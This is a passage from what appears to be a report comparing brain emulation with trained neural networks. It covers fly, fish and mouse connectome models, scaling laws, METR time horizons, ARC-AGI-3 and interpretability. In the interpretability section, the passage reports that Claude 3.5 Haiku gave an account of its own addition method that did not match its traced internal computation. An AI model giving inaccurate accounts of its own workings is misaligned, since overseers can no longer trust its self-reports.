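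Shiu's team set W using one known fact about feeding, that a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts should fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. With W fixed, they simulated feeding and antennal grooming, and compared the results with calcium imaging and with experiments that silenced or activated particular neurons. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 tests. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments supported this.

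This is impressive for a model with one fitted number. The researchers did not specify which of its 127,400 neurons carry a signal from taste to movement. But the score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would do. If the right answer had been "no effect" in 140 of the 164 tests, a model that always gave that answer would have scored 85 per cent. The researchers also needed to know which cells detect sugar and which one moves the mouthparts, and they chose two circuits that biologists had already studied closely.

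The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also lacks direct electrical junctions between cells, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals, although they mainly change how other neurons respond. Because of these omissions, it may reproduce short reflexes better than sleep or courtship.

### When the modeller knows what the circuit is for

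Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. This system repeats nearly the same circuit in hundreds of columns, so they could use a detailed map of a small region to represent the rest. They took the connections from the connectome and used data on gene activity to determine which synapses excite and which inhibit. They did not know how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of the synapses between any two types.

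The researchers found those values by training the network on scenes from *Sintel*, an animated film. They adjusted the unknown settings until a small decoding network could read the direction and speed of movement at each point from the neurons' activity. Although they never trained the main network to match recordings of real neurons, its cells came to respond much as the fly's do. Some reacted to light and others to dark, and T4 and T5, the fly's known motion-detecting cell types, became sensitive to direction. When the researchers altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the network performed much worse.

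So a connectome plus a task can replace many measurements. But unlike Shiu's model, this method required the researchers to know that these cells detect motion. In Marr's terms, they knew what the circuit computes and used training to find out how. Nobody could do the same for a region whose purpose is unknown, or for the whole brain, which has no single task to train on. Knowing what the circuit is for made it much easier to fill in the missing details, which supports part of Byrnes's case, but it doesn't support the claim that a general theory of intelligence must come first.

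Benjamin Cowley and colleagues tried to learn from behaviour instead. They filmed 459 courting pairs of flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in each group of males. Then they trained a network with a bottleneck of 23 units, one for each type, to predict the male's movements and song. When the data came from males with a silenced neuron type, they switched off the corresponding unit. They used no neural recordings in training, yet the units' activity had a correlation of about 0.35 with the activity of real neurons. This is a small-scale version of the functional distillation that a reader proposed to Byrnes. It recovered some of the brain's inner workings, but it required experiments inside the brain and left most of the variation unexplained.

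Another proposal is to measure how strongly neurons affect one another in a living fly. Its 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01 per cent share a synapse. Dean Pospisil and colleagues argue that researchers could measure only those, about two million pairs. This assumes that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other. Randi's results in the worm are a reason to test that assumption first.

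### Lifelike bodies without lifelike brains

The virtual fly that Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues described in 2025 can look far more convincing than any of these brain models, but it contains no fly connectome. It has 67 body segments and 102 ways to move its joints, and it walks, flies, makes rapid turns and steers through winding trenches. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network that the researchers trained by reward and by imitation of real flies.

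NeuroMechFly, a similar virtual body with 65 segments, comes a little closer to joining the two. In 2024 its developers connected it to Lappalainen's model of the visual system so that the virtual insect could follow another fly, but other methods still controlled the rest of its behaviour. A video of a simulated animal is therefore evidence for the brain model only where that model controls the behaviour. If a trained controller moves the legs, the video shows that engineers can simulate walking.

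Xiangxiao Liu and colleagues built simZFish, a robot designed to reproduce how a zebrafish larva uses the apparent movement of its surroundings to swim against a current and stay in place. They had identified the types of neuron involved from recordings of 3,070 cells in 12 fish, and they represented each population of similar neurons by a single unit. The robot held its position in moving water by sight alone, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit. But simZFish is brain-inspired engineering rather than emulation, because the researchers worked out what the circuit does and then wrote a simpler version of it.

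### Filming and predicting a fish's brain

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can film most of its brain through the skin. For a benchmark called ZAPBench, Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish about once a second for two hours. They held its head still and showed it patterns of light that prompt a larva to turn, startle or swim. Voltage imaging, which uses a protein that responds directly to a neuron's electrical signal, is fast enough to record single spikes. One team has used it to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a single fish at more than 200 frames a second.

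A network trained on most of the ZAPBench film could predict the next moments of brain activity fairly well, but its predictions were worse further ahead. Training it first on two other fish didn't help, which may mean what it learned was specific to one animal. The researchers are also mapping the wiring of the fish they filmed. When the map is finished, anyone will be able to test whether adding the wiring improves the predictions, and by how much.

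A smaller experiment gives some reason for optimism. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a part of one fish's brainstem that holds the eyes steady. These cells receive brief commands to move the eyes and have to keep a lasting record of where the eyes ended up. The researchers built a very simple model in which each neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by the number of synapses, and used earlier studies to decide which connections excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varied across groups of neurons in 20 other fish.

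The prediction was about populations of cells, so the model could be wrong about many individual cells and still pass. Biologists also already knew what this circuit does. Even so, the result, together with Shiu's, suggests that synapse counts carry a lot of information about function in circuits that do one fairly simple job.

### Digital twins of the mouse

The largest dataset that combines wiring and activity comes from a mouse. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions of 80 minutes, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses. Software makes mistakes when it traces the fibres, and by January 2025 people had corrected the tracings of a little over 1,700 axons.

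Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) built a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, a neural network that predicts the activity of individual neurons. They trained it on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in mice watching natural films. One part of the network uses the film and the position of the pupil to work out what reaches the eye. Another takes in behaviour such as running speed. A shared core processes the output of these parts, and a final stage converts the result into predicted activity for each neuron. For a new mouse, the researchers could keep the core fixed and retrain only the other parts, which gave better predictions than training a separate network from scratch for each animal. The simulated neurons also responded most strongly to the same angles and positions in the visual field as their real counterparts.

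A digital twin of this kind is a simulation built without information about the real connections, so it can't show what would happen if someone cut a particular synapse. Wang's team applied the trained-network route to a piece of brain, and the resulting model predicts responses to new films well. This may be the most useful kind of model for many experiments, but it does little to show whether wiring and components are enough to produce behaviour.

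In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and a surrounding ring of 179,000 simpler ones. They had no complete wiring map, so they inferred the connections from many experiments and adjusted their strengths until each layer fired at realistic rates. Some of the model's predictions about wiring later proved correct. But researchers in another study found that the model didn't match the pattern of electrical current flowing in and out of cells at each depth of the real cortex. They had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

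The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, built a larger model of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its software placed realistic neuron shapes in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and pruned the connections to match measured densities. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain is realistically connected only "in the statistical sense".

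### Billions of neurons with the wrong wiring

Some simulations are as large as a human brain. In 2021 Japanese researchers ran a model of the human cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It used 82,944 processors of the K supercomputer and ran 578 times slower than real time. A later Chinese model, the Digital Twin Brain, has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

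The Chinese team took its wiring from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 44,000 such cubes, each with roughly two million neurons on average. The scans suggest how densely one cube connects to another, but not which individual neurons connect, so the program assigned those connections at random.

An engineer could copy a pocket calculator the same way, by taking the right number of transistors and connecting each to the right number of others, chosen at random. The copy would have the same parts and use a similar amount of electricity, but it would not add. A person's knowledge lies largely in the details that such statistics leave out.

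The Digital Twin Brain reproduced brain-scan signals well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex during a visual task. But the researchers had adjusted its settings to match those scans, and each measurement averages over an enormous number of neurons, so many different wirings could produce the same signal. These projects show that computers can handle models of this size, which supports Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that somebody could build a big enough machine, at least for very simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues rightly treat the projects as feasibility tests.

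Schons thinks no existing brain model is fully biologically accurate. He says a faithful emulation needs, among other things, verified wiring, varied cell types, neurons with several compartments, chemical signalling, connections that grow and disappear, timing to the millisecond, and a virtual body. BAAIWorm has detailed neurons and a body but too few cells. Shiu's fly model has enough cells but includes hardly any chemistry.

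### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how far perfect data would get neuroscientists. They used the simulated 6502, a chip that enthusiasts had copied transistor by transistor, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They knew every connection and could record every transistor at every moment. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience and compared the results with what engineers already knew about the chip.

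First they removed each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study patients with damage to different parts of the brain. Just under half of the removals made no difference, and just under half stopped all three games. A few stopped only one game, but no transistor is specific to a game. Each belongs to some general circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, which the other games may not have needed in the same way. A naive researcher might still conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

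The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although the chip has no brightness detectors. A technique for finding the main patterns in large recordings picked out the chip's clock signal, but an analyst who didn't already know about clocks would have had trouble recognising it. None of the methods revealed how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

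Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscience lacks good methods as well as data. Their experiment may somewhat understate how well existing methods work on brains. They applied standard analyses without repeatedly forming and testing guesses, as a determined team would, and a brain, unlike the chip, often keeps working after it loses a single part. Researchers have also learned what many fly neurons do by silencing them. Still, someone can understand every component of a system and have a recording of everything it does without understanding the algorithms it uses.

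The result supports the argument for emulation, though. The enthusiasts' simulated chip ran the games throughout the experiment even though these methods could not explain how it worked, and advocates of emulation say the same will happen with brains. The experiment is a much bigger problem for people who hope to build brain-inspired AI by collecting neural data and inferring the algorithms from it.

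Removing the same part from a brain and its copy is a good way to check the copy, because a faithful copy should fail in the same way as the original, but it is a poor way to learn what the part is for. Shiu's silencing tests check a model in this way, which partly answers Byrnes's worry about how to check one.

### From small brains to human ones

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that employs one of the report's authors, said that researchers have basic models of nearly all the neurons in the worm and the fly, but only of certain regions of the mouse brain. It expects human brain emulation to be decades away.

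Larger brains are harder to record partly because light scatters in tissue. Microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and most of a mouse's brain is deeper than that. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible, so an emulator would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They propose learning how to do this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying what they learn to bigger brains.

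This plan works only if the relationship between structure and function carries over from one species to another, and it may not. Many of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes. Even mammals differ from one another, and one study found that monkey neurons receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons. Researchers could partly check the human components using brain tissue that surgeons sometimes remove from patients. Neuroscientists can keep slices of this tissue alive, so they could predict a cell's response from its structure and then measure it. This would test the components but not whether a whole brain made from them works.

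Failure to emulate a small animal's brain would be more informative than success. If a fly model with complete wiring and carefully measured components still behaved wrongly, it would be missing something important that a human emulation would probably need too. A successful fly model would show how much detail is enough for a fly, but a human brain might need more, particularly for memories that last for decades.

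Learning is the biggest gap between these experiments and human-level AI. A real fly remembers being rejected by a mate and changes its behaviour. Shiu's model can't learn this way because its synapses never change, and the zebrafish and mouse models are trained once and then fixed. Most successes so far involve reflexes, vision and movement over a few seconds.

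## What the record of AI systems shows about building without theory

While neuroscientists were mapping the nervous systems of worms and flies, engineers built programs that hold conversations and write software. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) reports that such programs also solve open problems in mathematics. The engineers built them without copying a brain or having a theory of intelligence. These programs are the most direct evidence of how much a builder has to understand, but interpreting that evidence requires knowing which parts the engineers designed and which came out of training.

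### How to make a large language model

Developers first collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and junk, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens.

They also choose an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that turns a string of tokens into a prediction. Nearly all large language models use some form of the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. It represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, and a small network then processes each list separately. GPT-3 had 96 layers and 175 billion weights, and the weights were all set at random before training.

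During pretraining, the network reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct token a probability p, its error, or loss, is

L = −ln p.

A network that gave the right token a 20 per cent chance has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight w would alter the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

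new w = w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

where η is a small step size. It repeats this across the whole body of text.

The resulting network continues a text well but often fails to answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. More recently they have added reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for solving problems. This works best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the solution.

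Researchers designed the transformer's basic plan for reasons they could explain, and they chose next-token prediction as the training goal. They found many of the other details by trial and error, including the step size used in training and the mixture of training texts. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google tried several versions of the small network inside each layer and found that some worked better than the usual one. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Many later models use one of his versions. Nobody wrote rules for grammar, French or addition, so any ability the network has in them came from training.

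### Scaling laws

Builders can often predict how much better a larger network will be before they train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that, given enough text, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights and N₀ is a constant. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. That 5 per cent improvement was the same for small networks and for ones a thousand times larger.

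Kaplan's team measured the exponent and had no theory from which to derive it. They also drew a costly conclusion from their measurements, that a builder with more computing power should spend most of it on a bigger network and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind ran new experiments and fitted a different formula, in which D is the number of training tokens:

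L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The loss would never fall below 1.69, however large the network or its training set, presumably because no one can fully predict what a writer will say next. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Training a network a quarter of that size on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly the same computing power, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94. DeepMind trained such a network, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

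Theorists have since proposed several explanations for these curves, but none has won general acceptance. Still, the trained-network route has a quantity that improves at a known rate as people spend more, and the search for a theory of intelligence does not. That quantity is loss, which is an uncertain guide to ability. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 on two-digit addition, it got every sum right, while a version with 13 billion weights got only about half right. Nothing in the loss curve indicated that this jump was coming. Anyone using these laws to predict when human-level AI will arrive would have to know what loss it requires, and loss may not even be the right thing to measure.

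### How far these systems have come

METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures AI in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, timed on skilled people, that a model completes half the time. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the 12-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the three-hour ones. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

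The horizons in the table up to February 2026 are from Timothy Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last figure is from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
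| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled about every five months, faster than the seven months METR first reported for the period since 2019. The recent values are very noisy. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. Using either end of that interval still gives a doubling time between three and a half and six months. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026.

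In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praised the care with which METR built its tasks but objected to rating a problem's difficulty by how long people take over it, and a model by the problems it gets right half the time. William Fithian's (2026) reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, partly supports him. It found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, human time tracked difficulty for AI fairly well, so the measure is uneven but still meaningful.

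A larger problem is that the tasks are, by METR's description, self-contained, clearly specified and mostly about software. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a newly hired person who doesn't know the project. Models did worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

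Companies' records of their own work also give lower figures than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that would take four to eight. A success rate slightly below half on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a horizon of perhaps three hours on this kind of work, a small fraction of the benchmark figure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI does in real research, and that the gap is widening. He is right about current performance, but the trend is harder to judge, because the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months and the company itself estimated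 both the lengths of the tasks and the agents' success.

None of these measures tests how a model copes with something unfamiliar, which was the point of the parable of the calculators. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two main results. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a minimal set-up, the same for every company's models, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent when the set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

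ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. In the more favourable set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised the testers, who had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need more exploration than people. Astra also invented a compact notation to record where objects were and how they interacted.

The result is strong evidence against the view that networks can only replay what their training text contained, because such networks should have failed at these games, much as the calculators failed at two hundred plus two hundred. However, developers can study the public games and learn what sort of puzzle to expect. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite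 endings, while real life usually has neither.

Whether such systems are general therefore depends partly on the definition. If "general" means able to do nearly all of a person's cognitive work, an agent that fails at half of its short research tasks and designs poor experiments isn't yet general. But calling it narrow would be equally hard to defend, because the same network writes code, discusses philosophy, though badly, and wins at games it has never seen.

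### The proposals that Yudkowsky mocked

Two of the suggestions that *Artificial Addition* presents as foolish come close to describing a language model. One is a machine that picks up sums from the web, and the other is a network that does arithmetic without its creators learning how it does so.

GPT-3 did both of these things, imperfectly. It got all the two-digit additions right, 80 per cent of those with three digits, about a quarter of those with four and about a tenth of those with five. It had mostly worked the answers out rather than memorised them. When OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test, they found only 17. But whatever procedure the network used became unreliable as the numbers grew.

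The person in the parable who wanted to train a network left out most of the work. Simple networks that connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next did not scale well, and researchers spent decades finding designs that did. But they learned mostly about training networks, and they never had to discover the laws of arithmetic.

The 2023 post *The world where LLMs are possible* asks why Yudkowsky did not foresee the success of language models. Learning language is an absurd way to learn arithmetic, but it might be a sensible route to intelligence. Language is part of intelligence, and people have written down much of what they know, including how to reason. The post suggests that Yudkowsky missed this because he thought intelligence was simpler than language and that all its abilities followed from some core principle expressible in the mathematics of probability. Language models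 are evidence that there may be no such principle, although the post says they are not proof.

The success of trained networks is fairly weak evidence against the idea that intelligence has a compact core. Training could have produced such a core that is hard to find among billions of weights, as evolution could have done in the brain. Or the core could exist in people, and language models could work without it because they learn from what people produce. The success of trained networks is much stronger evidence against the claim that nobody can build a capable machine without first having a theory of intelligence.

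The people in Yudkowsky's parable were trying to make a calculator, and by that standard the one with the neural network succeeded. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that building a thing leaves its builders as confused as before, since a file of 175 billion numbers would teach them almost nothing about what intelligence is. This is a fair point, and it leaves his worry about safety unresolved.

### What anyone knows about the inside of a network

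*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown." Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which procedures a network's weights encode by examining the network and altering parts of it to check.

Addition has been a favourite subject. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. They discovered that it turned numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle and 60 degrees more, so the answer is 2 o'clock. The network combined the angles with the identity

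cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which nobody had taught it. Another team then found that networks of a slightly different design, trained on the same kind of sums, could settle on a different procedure.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described the standard method of carrying the one. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote a long study of how the same model determines when to start a new line of text.

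Interpretability research explains only a tiny share of what a large model can do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that interpreting networks with billions of parameters "remains an unsolved problem". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The history of invention mostly supports his claim, since Newcomen and the Wright brothers at least knew how their machines worked. Amodei hoped that by 2027 researchers would be able to detect most of a model's problems by examining its insides.

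Some cognitive scientists object to calling artificial neural networks a mystery. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that people know the structure of these networks because people designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and what function they are trained to approximate. The three consider the label inappropriate at best and say it helps companies sell AI. They add that every computing system, even a pendulum, sometimes behaves in ways nobody can predict, and experts still understand it.

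A programmer who blogs as kripken replied, using Marr's levels, that Guest and her co-authors are right about the top level (what the network is for) and the bottom level (the arithmetic), but that there is a gap at the middle level, the algorithm. If you want to beat a chess program, knowing that it plays chess and having its computer on your desk won't help much. But if you learn that it looks only three moves ahead, you can set a trap that takes four.

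Guest and colleagues, whom kripken quotes, also argue that thousands of units should be no harder to understand than one, since each does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that everyone agrees we understand. He replies that combining units changes what they can do. A single unit can't pick out the legal moves in chess, while a large enough network can in principle carry out any algorithm. Physicists likewise understood how two billiard balls collide long before they had a theory of how vast numbers of colliding particles behave.

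Guest and her co-authors do accept that people don't understand the data stored in a network. The clock networks are a problem for this position because they used different procedures, even though they were built from nearly the same parts and learned from the same kind of sums for the same purpose. Researchers had to look inside each network to find out which procedure it used. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that dismissing language models as mere next-token prediction or matrix multiplication cannot settle arguments about the mechanisms that produce their behaviour.

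The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. In the terms used for the pocket calculator, the makers of a language model have complete component understanding and very little algorithmic understanding. They can read any unit directly, copy the network perfectly, run it a million times and change any weight. Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain, yet even with it, explaining how a model adds two small numbers has taken years. Like the results from Jonas and Kording's simulated chip, this supports emulation more than it supports the plan of mapping a brain and then reading off its algorithms.

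### What AI took from neuroscience

Zador and colleagues open their paper by claiming that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". If so, the trained-network route would owe much of its success to people who studied brains. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training and a co-founder of DeepMind, had made a similar case with three colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). So had Zador and others in a 2023 paper that called for more neuroscience-inspired AI research.

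Early neural networks drew on ideas from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic gate, and in the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine from similar units. The influence is even clearer in convolutional networks. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based a network on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex, and Yann LeCun later trained networks of the same kind to read handwriting.

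Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychology experiments on how animals learn from reward, which needed no knowledge of neurons. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method that learns from the difference between the reward it predicted and what happened next. Neuroscientists noticed in the 1990s that dopamine cells seem to signal this kind of difference, so in this case a theory from computing helped explain the brain.

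Attention, the transformer's central operation, is the weakest example. Zador and colleagues say it draws on a principle of the cortex, that a brain must allocate its limited resources selectively. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced it for machine translation in 2014 with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, recalls trying to avoid encoding a whole sentence as one list of numbers. He said the idea came from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

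Backpropagation, the method that calculates the slope for every weight, is an application of calculus, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains could do anything like it. Modern language models therefore contain little from neuroscience beyond the general idea of layers of simple units with adjustable connections. No one can say how long engineers would have needed to find that idea without the brain as an example. But even where they clearly borrowed from the brain, they took a principle that can be stated in a sentence or two. None of them needed a connectome, so this history supports brain-inspired AI but gives little support to emulation.

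*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of an August 2025 workshop of about seventy people, argues that AI will need neuroscience again. It identifies three weaknesses in current AI. AI handles the physical world badly, and no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most deployed systems stop learning when their training ends, whereas a doctor improves with each patient. AI systems also use far more energy and data than animals do. Zador and colleagues think larger versions of present systems are unlikely to close these gaps. The gaps are real, but the prediction is less secure, and it comes from people seeking support for the alternative. ARC Prize's testers also expected an efficiency gap to last, but it closed within the year in their own games.

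### Is a principle still missing?

LeCun, who defended engineering without theory in 2017, is now one of the best-known critics of relying on language models. In Paris in September 2026, he said they were not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. The design he favours predicts an internal summary of a scene rather than every detail.

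A month later he gave his reasons in Seoul, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. This comparison leaves out the teenager's sixteen years of watching things move. LeCun would probably agree, since he thinks people acquire their model of the world in those years.

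LeCun's claim would be hard to defend if a robot controlled by a descendant of today's language models learned to drive, or to cook in a stranger's kitchen, after about as much practice as a person needs. Astra's results already count against any broader claim that such models can't work out how an unfamiliar world behaves, but they come from a game on a grid, which is far simpler than a kitchen. Language models are now trained on images and video too, and if one of these succeeded, LeCun could say that it had become a world model, so he would need to specify beforehand which designs count as his.

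Marcus has a similar problem. He has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples and that reliable AI will have to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. When language models improved after gaining the ability to write and run programs, he said in 2025 that this vindicated him, because a program is a set of explicit rules. He has a point, but on that reading almost any success by a model that uses software tools would confirm his theory. A fairer test would be whether a network stays reliable on long, unfamiliar problems without such tools. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. The scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, which came from other set-ups, are harder for Marcus to explain.

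Byrnes, whose eight examples count against emulation, believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. In his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom* he places it in the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which nobody has yet worked out. He doesn't expect language models to reach human level by getting larger. He argues that they get most of their abilities by imitating people, whereas humans invented language, farming and mathematics with nobody to imitate.

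This is the most interesting of the three positions because it accepts that trained networks can be extremely useful but denies that they will do everything people do. Byrnes can cite the poor evaluations that models designed for METR, since he would expect an imitator to struggle to choose what is worth investigating. His view would be hard to maintain if a group of language models, left alone for years with no new human work to learn from, started a new field of science that people found worth studying.

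## Cost and milestone forecasts for brain emulation

Emulation looks easier to forecast than the discovery of the learning algorithm that Byrnes places in the cortex. It requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a working model, and running the model on a computer. People can track the price of microscopy and computing from year to year. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom considered this an advantage over AI research, which had no clear measure of how close it was to success.

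### The slowest prerequisite sets the date

Emulation needs all three capabilities, so it can't arrive before the last of them. Suppose a forecaster gives each one a 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2045, and suppose they are independent. The chance that all three are ready by then is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent.

The chance of having all three capabilities reaches 50 per cent when each one has a chance of about 79 per cent. If each is forecast for 2045, and the forecaster's uncertainty about each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, that happens in about 2057. Someone who expects emulation in 2045 from these forecasts is therefore about 12 years too early.

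The three capabilities aren't fully independent, since a rich government that wanted an emulation would pay for all of them. If they always arrived together, the chance of having all three by 2045 would be 50 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if they were independent. The true figure is probably between the two.

The technologies needed for emulation also differ in how predictable they are. Sandberg and Bostrom note that computers improve because of a huge commercial market, while microscopy depends mostly on research grants. Some of the work, such as handling enormous numbers of tissue blocks or estimating a synapse's settings from its image, has few uses outside emulation. Few people work on it, so it is the hardest part to forecast. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), who asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063, added a simulated body and environment to the list of prerequisites. They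 were especially uncertain whether anyone would develop tiny probes to record neurons inside a living brain.

### Computing power at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail, and when a million dollars would buy it. They used two rates of progress. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 6.4 years on ordinary machines and every 3.7 years on supercomputers.

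| What the model includes | Operations per second | Year affordable, ordinary computers | Year affordable, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
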